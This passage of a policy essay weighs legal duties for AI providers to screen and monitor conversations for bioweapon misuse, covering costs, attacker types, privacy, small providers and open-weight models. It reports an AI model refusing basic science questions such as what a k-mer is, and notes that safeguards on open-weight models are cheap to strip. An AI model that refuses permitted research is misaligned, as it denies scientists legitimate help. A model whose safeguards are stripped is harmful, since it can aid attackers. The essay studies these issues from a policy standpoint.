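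Even a precise estimate of uplift would not settle whether the duties should be compulsory. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that a novice starts a pandemic, that the pandemic would do $10 trillion of harm, and that a duty would remove half of the risk that AI adds. The duty would be worth about $21 million a year if AI multiplied the chance by 1.42, and about $158 million a year if AI multiplied it by 4.16. But neither multiplier measures the chance of an attack, and the starting probability is a guess. If it were 1 in a million, both values would be a tenth as large.

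These values can still be compared with the cost of a duty. In the earlier example of a provider with 100 million conversations a day, reviewing every flag from a single classifier took about 1,460 people. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost $146 million a year. Adding a second classifier reduced the number to 15 people, or $1.5 million a year. On these assumptions, screening with two classifiers at one large provider would be worth its staffing cost even with the smaller multiplier, but screening with one would barely be worth it with the larger multiplier.

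### Whom a duty could stop

In August 2026, RAND published a strategy with nine layers of defence against AI-enabled biological attacks. Three restrict access to dangerous information and tools, one expands screening of materials, two detect misuse and share warnings, and three try to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks. Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step, and that an attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it.

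The strategy divides attackers into six profiles, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). A lone novice is the easiest to stop, because the project may end without information or materials. Suppose 100 novices try, half of them use a provider's model, and the provider's checks stop 60% of that half, leaving 70. If DNA suppliers then catch 72% of the orders, as they would under Sentinel Bio's minimum targets for 2030, about 20 novices get through, compared with 28 if the provider had no checks. The benefit of the provider's checks would be smaller if they and the suppliers' checks tended to catch the same careless people.

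A trained group needs less help and is better at hiding its purpose. Anthropic's five biological cases involved professional scientists, and its classifiers allowed much of their work. Screening each message is unlikely to stop such a group. Monitoring has a better chance, especially if providers and DNA suppliers can combine what they know. No single company can collect all the signals left by a group that tries several models and buys from several suppliers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's reasoning that these signals look ambiguous separately but suspicious together.

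A state programme has its own laboratories and can run models on its own computers. RAND thinks access controls may not stop such programmes, so a government would have to deter them by raising the cost of an attack or the chance of getting caught. A monitoring duty could still provide intelligence if state scientists used a commercial model, as some of Anthropic's users did. But blocking their questions would probably only delay them.

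RAND considered only attacks about ten times as severe as the Covid-19 pandemic or worse, so its ranking of attackers doesn't necessarily apply to a chemical poisoning, where one person with a modest amount of material can kill several people. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest layers would take more than four years to build, whereas large providers already run classifiers. A duty could extend classifiers to other providers much sooner, though classifiers would mostly stop the least capable attackers.

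### Objections and replies

#### Private conversations

People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and crimes, and a monitoring duty would require a company to examine those conversations for the state's purposes. Once the system existed, it would be easy to add other forbidden subjects, such as the political speech that China's rules cover. In the United States, compulsory searching also raises the constitutional problem discussed earlier.

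One reply is that the largest providers already scan conversations, under rules they write themselves. De Mello Barreto argues that without clear legal limits, companies may give the government more data than they have to. He suggests that a law could forbid the bulk transfer of conversations that no system has flagged, have an independent board check whether the scanning is being put to wider use, and let users sue if someone improperly accesses their data.

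These limits address the objection better for screening than for monitoring. Software can screen a message and then delete it, but account monitoring requires keeping a record for weeks. A strict monitoring duty would also end zero data retention in its current form.

#### Legitimate science

A duty to screen and monitor could make needless refusals more common. If a provider pays a $1 million fine for each dangerous answer its classifier misses, and loses a $240 yearly subscription for each biologist it drives away, it would save money by driving away up to 4,166 biologists to avoid one fine. Even without such a duty, Claude has sometimes refused questions as basic as what a k-mer is (a short stretch of a DNA sequence), according to bede.im.

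Restrictions on data and tools could also slow research. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Guerra proposes giving verified scientists tiered access to the most dangerous datasets. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists more access in September 2026.

A performance standard could counter the incentive to flag too much by penalising false alarms as well as missed attacks. Testing for false alarms would require harmless questions from working virologists and toxicologists, because ordinary traffic contains too few of their requests to show how often they are wrongly flagged.

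#### Small providers

The computing cost of screening can be low, but much of the remaining cost is fixed. A provider needs people who can review conversations about virology, secure storage for what they find and a lawyer who knows the rules. If this costs $2 million a year, a provider with 100 million users pays 2 cents per user, and one with 20,000 users pays $100. If screening were compulsory, many small providers would close or move abroad, and the market would be left to the companies that lobbied over the rules.

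Exempting small providers would save them money, but attackers would then know which services to use. Sharing the work seems better. A developer could publish a tested probe with its open-weight model, and several small services could pay for one review team. The free classifiers that LatchBio tested performed badly, so a government that imposed the duty should probably also pay for a good classifier.

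The law should also avoid making every host repeat expensive tests of the same model. The trial by Hong and colleagues took nearly 23,000 hours of participants' time. A small service could not run such a trial, but a developer or a public institute could run it once and share the results.

#### Downloaded models

Compulsory checks at providers could drive users to models that nobody monitors, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. According to Guerra, RAND tested several open-weight models and found their abilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. Removing their safeguards was cheap and easy, and she thinks many capable people could do it. In the bede.im comparison, an open-weight DeepSeek model answered, for 5 cents, a question that Claude Opus 5.5 refused.

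However, that comparison used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host models. The researchers had switched to an open-weight model, but their requests still went through providers that a law could cover. A duty limited to frontier laboratories would miss this traffic. Extending the duty to inference services would cover it, but would still miss people who run models on their own hardware.

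Displacement also affects more innocent users than guilty ones. If a strict rule drove away 1,000 researchers and one attacker, the provider could no longer monitor any of them, and the researchers would get used to working with unmonitored models. This is a good reason to avoid unnecessary refusals, but it does little to justify having no checks, because the people who stay with a familiar chatbot include novices who would not know how to run anything else.

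#### Rules that outlast their technology

If Congress had prescribed the best published method in early 2025, providers would have had to run separate classifiers on prompts and answers. Within a year, Anthropic had a system that needed about 3.4% as much computing power and seemed at least as hard to defeat, but the law would have kept companies on the older design. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* makes a similar point about fixed lists of dangerous DNA sequences.

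Legislators can keep the test from becoming outdated by putting the required result in the statute and letting an agency update the test. The agency would need enough money and staff to do this. It would also have considerable power over what people may ask AI systems, which is a reason to require the legislature to renew that power every few years.

### Which providers the duty should cover

A law could base the duty to comply on the model's capability, the number of users or the type of provider. The differences between these criteria are clearest for three companies: a frontier laboratory with its own chatbot, an inference service with 20,000 customers that runs a powerful open-weight model, and a popular site where people download models.

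| The duty depends on | Frontier laboratory | Small inference service | Download site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Applies | Applies | Applies, but the site has no conversations to screen |
| Number of users | Applies | Does not apply | Applies, with the same difficulty |
| Type of provider | Screen, monitor and verify sensitive uses | Screen and keep records | Check test results and remove versions altered to stop refusals |

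Capability is the trigger most closely tied to the danger, since a model that cannot help with a weapon needs no weapons classifier, but it is also the hardest to measure. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so o3 would have triggered a duty in 2025 under a threshold based on test questions. Models of the same generation would not have met a threshold based on novices completing laboratory work, judging by Hong and colleagues' trial.

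Without an agreed threshold, people can reach opposite conclusions about the same models. Guerra told Owens in August 2026 that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. Panjabi writes that Bill Gates has warned that AI crossed several this year, including bio-attack capability, but that nothing followed because nobody had decided beforehand how to respond. Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* recommended measurable "if–then" thresholds, which commit people to an action once a particular sign appears.

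One of Panjabi's triggers is evidence that someone without advanced expertise has used AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. This is closer to the real concern than a score on a question test, but the evidence could arrive late because a laboratory trial takes months. A legislature could require basic screening when a model passes the question test, and add costlier duties such as identity checks if novices using the model succeed in the laboratory.

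Users are much easier to count. The European Union already gives extra duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If one user in 10 million is an attacker, a chatbot with 100 million users has about ten, while the small service has a 1 in 500 chance of having even one. But attackers can choose which service to use, and if all ten moved to the small one because it was exempt, they would have access to a powerful model with nobody checking how they used it.

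User numbers are better suited to deciding how much a provider must do. A small service could run a standard classifier and send serious cases to a shared review team, while a frontier laboratory could employ its own investigators and publish detailed statistics.

The duties a provider can carry out depend on its type, so a download site would have to check models instead of conversations. The law would have to define these types by activity, because one company may offer several services. A download site that also runs models for paying customers can read their prompts, and for those customers it should have the same duties as any other inference service.
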